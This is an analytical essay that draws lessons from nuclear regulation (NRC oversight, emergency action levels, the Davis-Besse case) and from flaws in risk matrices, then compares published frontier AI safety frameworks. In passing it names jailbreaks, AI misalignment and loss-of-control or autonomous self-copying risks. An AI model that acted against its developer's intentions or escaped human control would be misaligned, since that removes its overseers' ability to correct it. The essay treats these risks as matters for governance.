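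Until recently, three White findings in one area of performance put a plant in column 3, just as one Yellow finding did. In *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025), Mirela Gavrilas, then the NRC's Executive Director for Operations, proposed that White findings no longer add up in this way, and that they no longer count if the operator found the problem itself. The Commission approved both changes on 26 January 2026 (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*), and they entered the manual that May.

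The case for the second change is that operators will look harder for faults if they aren't punished for finding them. Inspectors still have to check the repair. Gavrilas estimated that operators had identified about 20% of the White findings between 2015 and 2024, although old inspection reports often didn't make clear who had identified the problem.

Letting White findings accumulate is harder to defend. Gavrilas pointed out that no plant had reached column 3 through White findings alone since 2015, so the change was unlikely to hide a decline. But plants may have avoided a third White finding because it would have brought a tougher inspection. The risks from White findings also add up. Ten separate faults that each raise core damage frequency by 9 in a million together raise it by 90 in a million, just short of a Red finding. The new rule leaves a plant with all ten in column 2, whereas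 three could have put it in column 3 under the old rule.

The matrix also depends on inspectors finding faults. The NRC expected a planned reorganisation of its inspections to cut annual inspection hours by 37%. *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026) reported a proposed cut of 40% and quoted an NRC employee who said that inspectors had found significant problems the plants had missed. But Gavrilas reported that 65% of the 84 findings worse than Green in the ten years to 2024 were self-revealing or came from follow-up work and resident inspectors' annual samples. The NRC might still find most of those with fewer planned inspections. The other 35% came from NRC inspections of security, emergency preparedness and radiation safety, so cuts in these areas are more worrying.

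In a vote published by the NRC, one commissioner thought it premature to decide on some of the proposals before the agency understood their combined effect. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) raised the same concern in September about the NRC's wider reforms. The concern is reasonable because a plant could move to a better column if it became safer, if the rules changed or if inspectors checked it less often. The colour alone would not show which of these was the reason.

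### Emergency action levels

Nuclear plants also have action levels for accidents in progress. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC required every plant to sort emergencies into four classes and list the instrument readings or events that place an emergency in each class. The examples below follow the industry's standard scheme for a loss of electricity, which a reactor needs for cooling even after it shuts down.

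| Emergency class | General meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Notification of Unusual Event | Safety at the plant may be getting worse | Safety equipment has had no power from the outside grid for 15 minutes |
| Alert | Safety has worsened substantially, or may have | Only one source of power has remained for 15 minutes |
| Site Area Emergency | Major safety functions have failed or probably will | The plant has had no mains or generator power for 15 minutes |
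| General Emergency | Serious core damage is happening or imminent, and radiation could escape | The plant has no mains or generator power, and staff do not expect to restore it before the time limit set for that plant |

Staff have 15 minutes to declare an emergency once the control room has information showing that the plant has crossed a level. They then have another 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities. When a trigger includes a duration, staff must assess the situation during that time. For example, if a fire has to burn for 15 minutes to count, they should declare an emergency as soon as the 15 minutes are up, rather than discuss it for another 15 minutes.

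The shift manager in a nuclear plant's control room can declare an emergency without asking the company's head office. This avoids delay, especially at night, and leaves the decision to someone with less reason to worry about the share price. In a General Emergency, the plant recommends protective measures, but state or local officials decide whether to evacuate. An AI developer would face a similar division of authority. It could withdraw a model within minutes but could not close an airport or quarantine a city, so its action levels would have to specify whom to call.

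To apply these triggers, the shift manager needs to know which power supplies are working and how long the others have been out. Nobody has to estimate the chance of a meltdown during the emergency. Only the General Emergency in the table requires a forecast, a fairly narrow one of when the power will return.

Plants also practise classifying emergencies, which shows whether staff can follow the procedure before a real one occurs. The NRC has long scored how often staff classify emergencies correctly and on time in drills and real events, and a plant that falls below 90% gets a White indicator. Standing down leaves more to the judgement of the person in charge. The plant can move to a lower class when the condition has ended and it has met its own site's requirements.

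These rules may change soon. gHale (2026) reported in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* that the NRC had proposed a broad revision of its licensing and oversight regulations that would cover existing plants.

### Technical specifications

A reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which list the equipment that must work while the reactor is running. For each item they state what the operator must do if it fails, and how long it has. Many American plants have two emergency diesel generators per reactor. In the standard specifications for reactors built by Westinghouse, if one generator fails, the operator must:

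- check the power lines from the grid within 1 hour, and again every 8 hours
- establish within 24 hours that the other generator doesn't have the same fault
- repair the broken generator within 72 hours
- if it misses a deadline, shut the reactor down within 6 hours and cool it fully within 36

If both generators fail, the operator has 2 hours to fix one of them. A default rule covers failures that the drafters didn't foresee. If no listed action applies, the operator must begin preparing to shut down within an hour, shut the reactor down within 7 hours and cool it fully within 37.

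This is the clearest of the four systems because it has all five parts. The trigger is equipment that doesn't work, the licence holder has to act, and the obligation ends when the equipment is working again. The regulator doesn't have to prove that running with one generator is dangerous. If the licence holder misses the deadline, the shutdown follows automatically, and the licence holder is responsible for avoiding it.

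The repair times rest partly on judgement, since no one has found that a reactor with one generator becomes unsafe after exactly 72 hours. The NRC now lets some plants calculate longer repair times from the risk at the time, up to a fixed maximum of 30 days. This probably avoids some unnecessary shutdowns, but it makes the limit depend on risk estimates again, which a fixed time avoids.

Frontier developers could write rules of this kind for their safeguards. For example, if the system that monitors a model for misuse fails, a rule could require the developer to switch off the affected service unless it restores monitoring within four hours. Applying the rule would not require an estimate of how likely a catastrophe was during those four hours, although someone would have to decide beforehand that four hours was acceptable.

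### The Davis-Besse case

A reactor in Ohio shows what can happen when a regulator sees a warning sign before deciding how to respond. In early 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around metal nozzles in the lid of a reactor vessel. A crack that went all the way round could break off a nozzle and let cooling water pour out. That August, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the plants most likely to have the same problem to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait.

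Davis-Besse was one of those plants. Its owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002. In November 2001, NRC staff drafted an order that would have closed the plant by 31 December. After several meetings with the company, the agency dropped the order and agreed to let the plant run until 16 February 2002. In return, FirstEnergy ran the reactor slightly cooler and kept more of its backup equipment available.

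The plant shut down on 16 February as agreed. In March, workers repairing a cracked nozzle found a hole about the size of a pineapple in the reactor's lid. Boric acid in the leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held in the reactor's pressure at that spot, and it had started to bulge. Nobody was hurt, but the plant stayed shut for two years.

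The licence already contained an action level for this problem. The technical specifications allowed no leakage through the metal of the reactor's pressure boundary, and required the operator to shut down and cool the reactor within 36 hours if there was any. The reactor had probably met this condition for years, but the leak was too small for the plant's instruments to identify as a boundary leak, and boric acid deposits hid the lid from view. The deadline didn't help because nobody had confirmed the leak, and confirming it required the inspection that the company wanted to delay.

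Several official reviews followed, and they criticised different things:

- The NRC's own task force, in September 2002, concluded that the damage was preventable. It found that the agency, the company and the industry had failed to follow up on earlier experience of leaks.
- The NRC's Inspector General, in December 2002, concluded that a wish to reduce the financial cost to FirstEnergy had largely driven the decision on the date. He also found that the agency seemed to want absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant, when the absence of reasonable assurance of safety should have been enough. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, disputed the report.
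- The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that the NRC had no specific guidance for deciding when to shut a plant. It found that the staff's risk estimate was flawed and too low, and that even this estimate exceeded the levels the agency generally accepted.

That last finding is the most useful for anyone drafting an action table. The NRC's risk estimate exceeded its rough limit for acceptable risk, but nobody had written down what must happen next, so the staff and the company bargained over what to do.

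The hole was already there in December, so an earlier shutdown would have revealed it sooner but not prevented it. The NRC later estimated that the damage had added roughly a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage over the plant's last year of operation. If that risk was spread evenly, the 47 days between the two dates added about a 1 in 1,300 chance, though the last weeks were probably the most dangerous because the hole was growing. That is a large risk to accept for a more convenient date, and the people who accepted it did not know how large it was.

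### Is it better to fix the action in advance?

People judge a risk more honestly before they know how the answer will affect them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* makes this argument about AI companies, which have strong incentives to decide that a risk is acceptable once they have seen the estimate. A limit set beforehand makes that harder and makes it more likely that someone acts on the estimate. At Davis-Besse, each extra week of operation was worth a great deal to the plant's operator, and an AI developer with a finished model and a launch date would be in much the same position.

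Deciding early also saves time. A shift manager can classify an emergency within 15 minutes because other people spent months agreeing on what each reading means. Without that work, the manager might spend those 15 minutes working out who should be involved in the decision.

One objection is that the drafters may choose the wrong action. Shutting down a reactor during a heatwave could cause a blackout, and withdrawing an AI model could disable the hospitals or security teams that rely on it. Nuclear regulators address this by allowing controlled exceptions. In an emergency, NRC rules let a plant depart from its licence if this is immediately necessary to protect the public and no permitted action would work, but a licensed senior operator must approve the departure first. The Action Matrix also allows exceptions, with a named approver and a public memo, and the NRC requires its staff to examine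 why each one was necessary and whether the guidance should change. Regulators can then correct a bad rule while still acknowledging that the trigger occurred.

Gaming is a more serious problem. If crossing a threshold is burdensome, people will try to avoid crossing it, and lowering the measured risk may be easier than improving safety. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* acknowledges that risk thresholds may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. Even a simple count can create a bad incentive. If a plant gets a bad mark for each emergency shutdown, its operators have a small reason to hesitate before shutting it down.

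Physical triggers and independent measurement are only partial solutions. In 2006, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about a reactor's condition to avoid an early shutdown. A fixed action would also have failed if it had depended on those employees' reports. Whoever sets an action level should ask who supplies the evidence for the trigger and what that person stands to lose if the action is taken.

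Reactor operators can follow a strict rule about a broken generator because two people who inspect it will nearly always agree on whether it works. Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI are far less reliable, so *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends that they inform decisions about a model without determining them, and that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds. A developer can still commit in advance to a specific action when the estimates are uncertain. For example, it could commit to pausing a release and calling in outside reviewers whenever its experts' estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, which anyone who sees the estimates can check.

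## Checking a matrix for errors

If a matrix gives a hazard the wrong level, the person responsible will take the wrong action, even if the drafter chose the deadline and authority well. A drafter can find many of these errors with a calculator before anyone rates a hazard. The main check is to work out the smallest and largest risk each cell can contain, then compare the cells.

Risk here means expected harm, which is how often a harm occurs multiplied by its size. Drafters may have good reasons to depart from this measure, such as wanting extra protection against disasters, so a failed check isn't always a mistake. But they should be able to explain why the matrix fails.

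### The smallest and largest risk in a cell

A risk matrix can assign the same level and the same action to hazards with very different expected harm, which risk analysts call range compression. For example, a cell might cover 0.001 to 0.01 events a year and 10 to 100 deaths per event. Expected deaths in that cell range from 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 a year to 0.01 × 100 = 1 a year, a hundredfold difference.

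Every matrix has some range compression. A drafter could reduce it by halving the width of both bands on a logarithmic scale, so that each spans a factor of about three. Risks within a cell would then differ by up to a factor of ten, but the table would have four times as many cells, and the people filling it in would need to know each frequency to within a factor of three.

Rank reversal is more serious, because the matrix puts two hazards in the wrong order. Suppose the next row up covers 0.01 to 0.1 events a year and has a higher level. A hazard that occurs 0.009 times a year and kills 90 people each time causes 0.81 expected deaths a year. Another that occurs 0.011 times a year and kills 11 people each time causes 0.12. The first is almost seven times worse but gets the lower level, because its frequency is just below the row boundary. If a company followed the matrix and had only enough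 money to fix one of them, it would fix the less harmful hazard.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example that the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox and his colleagues built on revision C of the US military's system safety standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. The first loses 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the second. But each one-ounce leak counts as Negligible, so the first machine is rated Medium and the second High. Revision E would produce the same error, with the second machine rated Serious or High. Rating a week's total leakage instead of each leak would avoid the error.

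The table below shows the check for six cells of revision E, using its financial bands and example probabilities. The losses are per unit of exposure, and the programme chooses the unit.

| Cell | Level | Smallest expected loss | Largest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable, Critical | High | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Frequent, Marginal | Serious | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Remote, Catastrophic | Serious | $10 | No limit |
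| Frequent, Negligible | Medium | Close to $0 | $100,000 |
| Improbable, Marginal | Medium | Close to $0 | $1 |
| Occasional, Negligible | Low | Close to $0 | $1,000 |

The matrix ranks some hazards in an order that is hard to justify. An Improbable, Marginal hazard gets a Medium rating, though it costs less than $1 on average. An Occasional, Negligible hazard gets a Low rating, though its average cost can be nearly $1,000.

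### Cox's three conditions

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, worked out what a matrix must look like if its levels are to agree with the underlying numbers. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that explains Cox's paper, sets out three conditions:

- **Weak consistency:** every risk in the top level is larger than every risk in the bottom level.
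- **Betweenness:** a small rise in frequency and severity cannot take a hazard straight from the bottom level to the top. On a graph, any upward-sloping line from a Low cell to a High cell must pass through a cell with some other level.
- **Consistent colouring:** a cell is High if its risks reach as high as those in other High cells and none is as small as a risk in a Low cell. The reverse applies to Low cells. A cell that contains risks of both sizes, or lies between High and Low cells, gets a middle level.

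Cox applied the third condition only to the top and bottom levels because no matrix can satisfy it at every level. If risk is frequency times severity, points of equal risk form a curve, which the straight sides of cells cannot follow.

These conditions rule out many common designs. For example, a High cell cannot share an edge with a Low cell. If the lower row were Low and the upper row High, the hazard with 0.81 expected deaths would be rated Low and the one with 0.12 would be rated High. A High cell also cannot be in a row or column that starts at zero, because the cell would contain risks close to zero. A matrix that meets weak consistency therefore needs at least three levels.

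For a matrix with three rows, three columns and three levels, the conditions together allow only one arrangement:

| | Least severe | Middle | Most severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Most frequent** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Middle** | Low | Medium | Medium |
| **Least frequent** | Low | Low | Low |

A four-by-four matrix also has only one possible arrangement. The left column and bottom row are Low, the four cells in the top right corner are High, and the rest are Medium.

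The school canteen's matrix breaks the betweenness condition because a slightly more frequent and slightly more harmful fire can go from Low to High without passing through Medium. A fire expected every 13 months that narrowly misses the cook is rated Low, so the head cook only logs it. If the school expects the fire every 11 months and it puts the cook in hospital, the rating is High and the fryer goes out of use the same day. The jump is possible because the two cells touch at a corner.

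Copying Cox's arrangement would fix that, but it would also rate a fatal fire Low if the school expected one less than once in 50 years, which few schools would accept. The arrangement depends on each axis having a fixed maximum, so that a rare enough event always has a small expected harm. If the worst consequence class has no upper limit, its lowest-likelihood cell can contain risks as large as those in a High cell, and the third condition requires a middle level for that cell. This supports the military's decision to rate Improbable, Catastrophic hazards as Medium.

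Revision E also does fairly well on the other conditions. The smallest expected loss in a High cell is $10,000 and the largest in a Low cell is $1,000, so the matrix has weak consistency. No Low cell touches a High cell, even at a corner, so it also has betweenness. It fails consistent colouring because the Probable, Critical cell and the Frequent, Marginal cell cover the same expected losses, but only the first is High. The drafters may have wanted to be stricter about larger losses.

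A matrix that meets the first condition can still misrank risks in the middle levels. For example, a 2 in a million chance of losing $10 million (an expected loss of $20) is rated Serious, while a 90% chance of losing $90,000 (an expected loss of $81,000) is rated only Medium. Cox calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

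### When a coin toss does better

A matrix can do worse than chance if severe hazards tend to be rare and frequent ones mild. Cox showed this with a two-by-two matrix and a simple formula,

frequency = z − severity

where z is a constant. Let z be 0.75, and let frequency and severity each count as high above 0.5. A hazard is Medium if one of them is high and Low if neither is.

A hazard with a severity of 0.3 and a frequency of 0.45 has a risk of 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.135 and is rated Low. A hazard with a severity of 0.65 and a frequency of 0.1 is rated Medium, although its risk is 0.065, less than half as much. All the Low hazards have risks between 0.125 and 0.141, and all the Medium ones have risks below 0.125, so the levels put every pair of a Low and a Medium hazard in the wrong order. This is worse than tossing a coin, which would be right half the time.

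This happens because the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are about equal. The hazards in the middle of the range are therefore the worst, but the matrix rates them Low because neither number is high on its own.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, point out that safety work tends to create this pattern by making the most serious hazards rare. They looked for the problem in 1987–1996 data on 12 infections that patients could catch from blood transfusions in Canada. Severity and frequency had a correlation of −0.81, so the data met Cox's condition. The Low level covered a thousandfold range of risks, from 0.003 to 3 on their scale, but every infection rated Medium had a higher risk than every infection rated Low.

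The reversal appeared only when the test included four invented hazards that fitted the trend in the data. Two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, were rated Medium, while a real infection with a risk of 3 was rated Low. Cox's problem can occur with realistic data, but it did not occur among the real infections alone. This was a fairly easy test, though, because none of the infections fell in the two highest levels.

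### Adding up the scenarios

Checking one cell at a time also misses the total risk, as with the chemical site whose 20 scenarios each met the limit. If a developer gives each of 100 scenarios for the same catastrophe a frequency of 0.9 in a million a year, each one meets a limit of 1 in a million a year, but their combined frequency is 90 times that limit.

A drafter can't see this from the levels, because there is no rule for adding them. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an international standard on risk assessment that lists, among the limitations of matrices, that no particular number of low risks is equivalent to a medium one. A drafter who has not divided the limit among the scenarios beforehand has to add their frequencies for each type of loss. If one event could belong to several scenarios, the sum will be too high, but it is still a useful upper bound.

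The danger is greatest when a company uses the matrix to decide which scenarios to stop analyzing. If it drops all 100 scenarios because each is rated Low, it won't assess their combined risk.

### Errors in published matrices

In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel looked for these faults in technical papers from the oil and gas industry. According to a 2014 summary in the industry's journal JPT, *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, they began with 527 papers that mentioned risk matrices. They dropped those from before 2000, kept the ones that recommended matrices as best practice and demonstrated one, and removed papers that repeated an example, which left 30.

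All 30 matrices broke at least one of Cox's rules. In eight of them, a hazard in the middle level could have a larger expected loss than hazards in the top level. The sample covers only papers that promoted matrices, so it can't show how often companies make these errors in private. But engineers chose to publish these examples, so internal ones are probably no better. The sample also contains no evidence on whether the errors led to worse decisions.

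Many companies number the classes on each axis and multiply the two numbers to get a score. Thomas and colleagues scored three possible outcomes of a drilling problem this way. The last column shows each probability multiplied by the typical cost they assumed.

| Outcome | Probability | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | 5 × 4 = 20 (first) | 2 × 3 = 6 (second) | $1.2 million |
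| Loss of well control | 10% | 3 × 5 = 15 (second) | 4 × 2 = 8 (third) | $1.25 million |
| Blowout | 5% | 2 × 6 = 12 (third) | 5 × 1 = 5 (first) | $2.5 million |

Reversing the numbering of a matrix's classes can change how it ranks a risk. A blowout at the same well is the lowest priority if 6 is the worst class and the highest if 1 is the worst. Of the 30 papers, 25 gave the worst class the highest number and five gave it the lowest.

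Moving a boundary slightly can also change the ranking. Thomas and colleagues set the boundaries so that each was a fixed multiple of the one before, starting at 1%. A blowout with a probability of 5% tied for first place when the multiple was 2.2, which put one boundary at 4.84%. It dropped to last when the multiple was 2.25, which moved that boundary to 5.06%. Anyone who uses scores should reverse the numbering and shift each boundary a little to see whether the priorities change. The same check is worthwhile for numbered scales that rate jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past an AI model's safeguards.

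The papers also defined verbal labels differently. "Frequent" meant more than once a year in one and more than once in ten years in another. Thomas and colleagues cite an experiment in which the guidelines defined "very likely" as a probability above 90%, and participants still assigned it probabilities as low as 43%.

They also suspected that people avoid the ends of a scale. In six papers with enough data, 83% of the probability scores and 52% of the consequence scores were in the middle of the range. This is weak evidence of bias, because an even spread would put 60% of the scores in the middle three classes of a five-class scale, and many real hazards probably do belong there.

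### Can people read a correct matrix?

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people in the UK, matched to the population by age and sex. Participants answered questions about one or two hypothetical flood risks. Eighteen of the questions required them to compare risks, for instance to work out which of two flood defences reduced the likelihood more. This was difficult because each likelihood class stood for a probability five times that of the one before.

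In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw one of four formats. Those given a standard matrix answered an average of 7.6 of the 18 questions correctly, and those given a short paragraph of text answered 7.2, a difference that could be due to chance. A matrix with square cells did not help either. People given a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the dangerous corner averaged 7.75, a statistically significant but very small improvement on the text after adjusting for people's skill with numbers.

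The second experiment, with 1,273 people, also varied the labels on the classes. Some people saw 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, which showed how quickly the risk rose. The average score was 7.6 with the first set of labels and 10.4 with the second. People could answer some questions just by reading the second set of labels, but most of the gain remained when the researchers excluded those questions.

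The new labels also helped people who had only text. One text-only group scored 10.9, about the same as the best matrix group's 11.1. The numbers seem to matter much more than the grid. Writing the explanation along the axes instead of in a separate key made no overall difference.

The UK government used a matrix with growing cells in its 2020 National Risk Register, according to the leaflet *Which risk should I fix?* from the Winton Centre, the same research group. Even with the best version, participants got more than a third of the comparisons wrong. They were members of the public working with unnamed risks, so specialists might do better. Still, Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 93% correctly read graphs with ordinary scales but only 56% correctly read graphs with two logarithmic scales. An AI developer shouldn't assume that its board will understand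 a matrix because its engineers do.

### Which repairs work?

Logarithmic axes fix much of the ranking problem. If each class spans a factor of ten, the cells along a diagonal from top left to bottom right cover the same range of risks. Each cell covers a hundredfold range, and each diagonal starts ten times higher than the one below it, so neighbouring diagonals overlap but diagonals two steps apart do not. If the levels follow the diagonals and at least one Medium diagonal separates Low from High, every High risk will be at least as large as every Low one. A risk can still be larger than one rated a level higher, but by less than a factor of ten.

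This works only if the levels follow the diagonals. Vatanpour and colleagues used logarithmic axes, but they rated an infection Low even though it was one diagonal above two invented hazards that they rated Medium. The guarantee also fails for classes with no upper or lower limit. Logarithmic axes don't solve range compression or the problem of adding up scenarios, and they make the matrix harder to read unless the labels show the real figures.

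Nijs Jan Duijm, a Danish safety researcher, recommends scaling the classes and defining the colours more carefully. He also proposes replacing the cells with two continuous scales and plotting each hazard as a point. This removes range compression and lets the drafter draw the limit as a line, so a hazard's level no longer depends on where a row ends. The plot can also show an uncertain estimate as a bar instead of a point. However, the hundred scenarios would still appear as separate points below the line, and someone would still have to add up their risks.

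Krisper would abandon matrices. He prefers a method in which analysts estimate a range for each input, simulate many outcomes, and plot the chance of exceeding each size of loss. This method can both rank risks and total them. Thomas and colleagues also recommend quantitative methods, although they concede that a matrix may be better than nothing because it gets people to discuss the risks.

The case for replacing the matrix is strongest when its inputs are known precisely. If an oil company knows a probability to within a few percentage points, sorting it into a wide band loses useful information. But when AI experts' estimates of how often a catastrophe would occur range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 a year, that spread is a larger source of error than a tenfold band. A simulation would still help add up scenarios, but its output would be about as uncertain as the experts' estimates.

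A more modest response is to use matrices only for screening, so that a High or Medium rating leads to further analysis instead of a final decision. Vatanpour and colleagues also advise using matrices to inform decisions but not determine them. Rank reversal then matters less for hazards rated High or Medium, because an analyst will re-examine them. Nobody re-examines the hazards that are screened out as Low, so a company should judge each cell by the largest risk it can contain and add up the risks of the Low scenarios before dropping any of them.

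None of these repairs shows how much evidence supports a rating. Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, proposes recording the strength of knowledge behind each entry. Knowledge is strong if there are plenty of reliable data, the assumptions are reasonable, experts broadly agree and people understand how the hazard works, and weak if these conditions are missing. A fire frequency taken from a thousand canteens' logs would then look different from the head cook's guess, even if both belong in the same row.

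This would be valuable for AI, but it wouldn't correct the errors in the levels, and somebody would still have to decide how to respond to a weak rating. One option is to move the hazard up a row until there is better evidence. That works if only a few entries are weak. But nearly all entries for catastrophic harms from frontier models would be weak, so the rule would raise almost every rating and do little to show which hazard deserves attention first.

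## Comparing the published frontier AI frameworks with a risk matrix

Few AI developers have published enough detail for these checks. Most developers define severe harm with a phrase or a single figure, give no scale of likelihood, and tie their safeguards to what a model can do. NVIDIA and Cohere come closest to a risk matrix because they rate likelihood as well as severity.

The table below compares eight developers. Most entries for the last six come from *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a SaferAI study of framework versions published before February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the companies that had published or updated fuller frameworks by mid-2026, so their current versions may be more specific.

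| Developer and version | Severity | Likelihood | Limit on risk | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | One cut-off: thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No scale | No probability | Safeguards before release at "High"; development halts at "Critical" | Company leaders, advised by a safety group |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | One cut-off: over 50 deaths or $1 billion | OpenAI makes estimates but gives no scale | "Acceptable levels", with no figure | No release until safeguards reduce the risk enough | OpenAI's US and Irish companies |
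| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Described in words | Words such as "very unlikely", in separate reports | No figure | A company plan for each threshold; delays in certain competitive situations | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind (before February 2026) | "Severe harm", undefined | None found | None found | Safeguards that it "may" use | Unclear who can halt a release |
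| Meta (before February 2026) | A list of catastrophic outcomes | None found | Outcomes to prevent, with no probability | Stops development if mitigations fail | No risk officer found |
| Microsoft (before February 2026) | Levels of capability | None found | No probability | Security measures for high-risk models | A related role, with little detail |
| xAI (August 2025) | One cut-off: over 100 deaths or $1 billion | None found | No probability | "May temporarily" shut a system down | No risk officer found |
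| NVIDIA (before February 2026) | A score | A score | No probability | No firm commitment to halt | No risk officer found |
| Cohere (before February 2026) | Low to Very High | Low to Very High | No probability | No firm commitment to halt | A related role, with little detail |

### How much harm counts as severe?

OpenAI's two frameworks set different thresholds for harm. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements, covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, the *Preparedness Framework* threshold is 40 times higher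 for people and 200 times higher for money.

OpenAI acknowledges that the documents may define catastrophic risk differently, because it uses the Preparedness Framework both for its own approach and for research. Differing definitions are workable, but readers need to know which one a company used to interpret its claim that a model poses no risk of severe harm.

The lower figures match those in California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). The law also counts serious injuries, so an attack that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet its figure for people but not OpenAI's. Both definitions apply to single incidents, so if a model contributed to 100 separate accidents that killed 40 people each, the 4,000 deaths would not meet either figure for people. The law covers "foreseeable and material" risks but sets no numerical threshold for likelihood.

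xAI's cut-off is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. SaferAI found no equivalent figure for loss of control, meaning a model that people can no longer direct or shut down. The figure also limits only the size of the harm. A one-in-ten chance of 100 deaths and a one-in-ten-million chance are very different risks, and xAI's definition doesn't separate them.

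Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines catastrophic risk as the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and specifies no number of deaths. Anthropic addresses SB 53's definition in a separate compliance document. One of the policy's thresholds is more concrete, covering new chemical or biological weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

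Meta names outcomes instead of counting deaths. Two examples are an automated break-in to a large company's fully updated computer network and widespread economic damage from fraud. These are easier to picture than a number, and SaferAI gave Meta its highest score for describing the risks it won't tolerate. But a reader can't tell which outcome Meta considers worse, or how much damage from fraud counts as widespread.

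### Who rates likelihood?

NVIDIA defines risk as "likelihood x severity x observability". Engineers use a similar third factor in failure analysis, where a fault gets a worse score if people are unlikely to notice it in time. This factor makes sense in a factory, where an inspector who spots a cracked part can throw it away, but it is less useful for harms that nobody can reverse once they are noticed.

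In an invented example, each factor is scored from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst, and the three scores are multiplied. A model that helps someone start a pandemic might score 1 for likelihood, 5 for severity and 2 for observability, for a product of 10. A model that often writes slightly faulty code might score 4, 1 and 3, for a product of 12. The faulty code takes priority, partly because a pandemic is easier to notice and so scores lower on observability. A company can avoid this by multiplying only likelihood and severity, and using observability to decide where to add monitoring.

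SaferAI called NVIDIA's scoring sophisticated but found no apparent connection between the scores and specific risk scenarios. Without that connection, an outsider can't check why a hazard received a 2 instead of a 4.

Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of harms as Low, Medium, High or Very High. SaferAI gave Cohere 75% for prioritising the most severe and probable risks, the highest score among the twelve companies it assessed. However, Cohere applies its ratings to broad harms rather than to the scenarios that could cause them.

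Cohere also leaves out radiological and nuclear risks and the risk that a model acts or copies itself autonomously, because it considers the methods used to study their likelihood immature. A company with less capable models may have good reasons to exclude such risks, but weak studies are a poor reason. The school canteen's three years without a fatal fire didn't show that a fatal fire was rare, and a lack of good studies is even weaker evidence that a risk is low.

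Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) expresses likelihoods in words. It claims that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely" in Anthropic's models. Misalignment means a tendency to act against the developer's intentions. The report also claims that the training of these particular models was "somewhat unlikely" to have produced unknown pervasive misalignment. These estimates give readers more to dispute than a bare statement that a model is safe, but "very unlikely" is as open to different readings as "Remote" is in the US military's standard.

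OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is still developing an approach for harmful manipulation, such as influence operations. Its governance framework does not include the estimates or a scale for rating them.

### Tiers of capability

Developers mostly use tiers of model ability instead of a matrix's rows and columns. In OpenAI's governance framework, a Tier 1 model offers little more help with biological weapons than a search engine does, or offers minor help to experts. A Tier 2 model can help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. A Tier 3 model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can carry out the whole engineering process without human involvement.

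Turning tiers into a risk matrix requires working out how each tier affects both the frequency and the severity of attacks. If two people a year are willing and able to release a known pathogen, a Tier 2 model might raise that number to 20 by helping novices. Attacks would then be ten times as frequent, and the hazard would move up a row. A Tier 3 model might help one of the original two make a pathogen that kills ten times as many people, which would move the hazard across a column.

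OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a tier through "a holistic judgment" of all the evidence. It treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may find ways to get more out of it. It has also treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. These rules are cautious, but they make it hard for an outsider with the same test results to predict OpenAI's decisions.

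Some thresholds contain numbers. One of OpenAI's, for AI that improves itself, is met if an improvement as large as the one from its o1 model to o3 takes a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and this pace lasts for several months. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of AI's own contribution, and seems likely to accelerate further.

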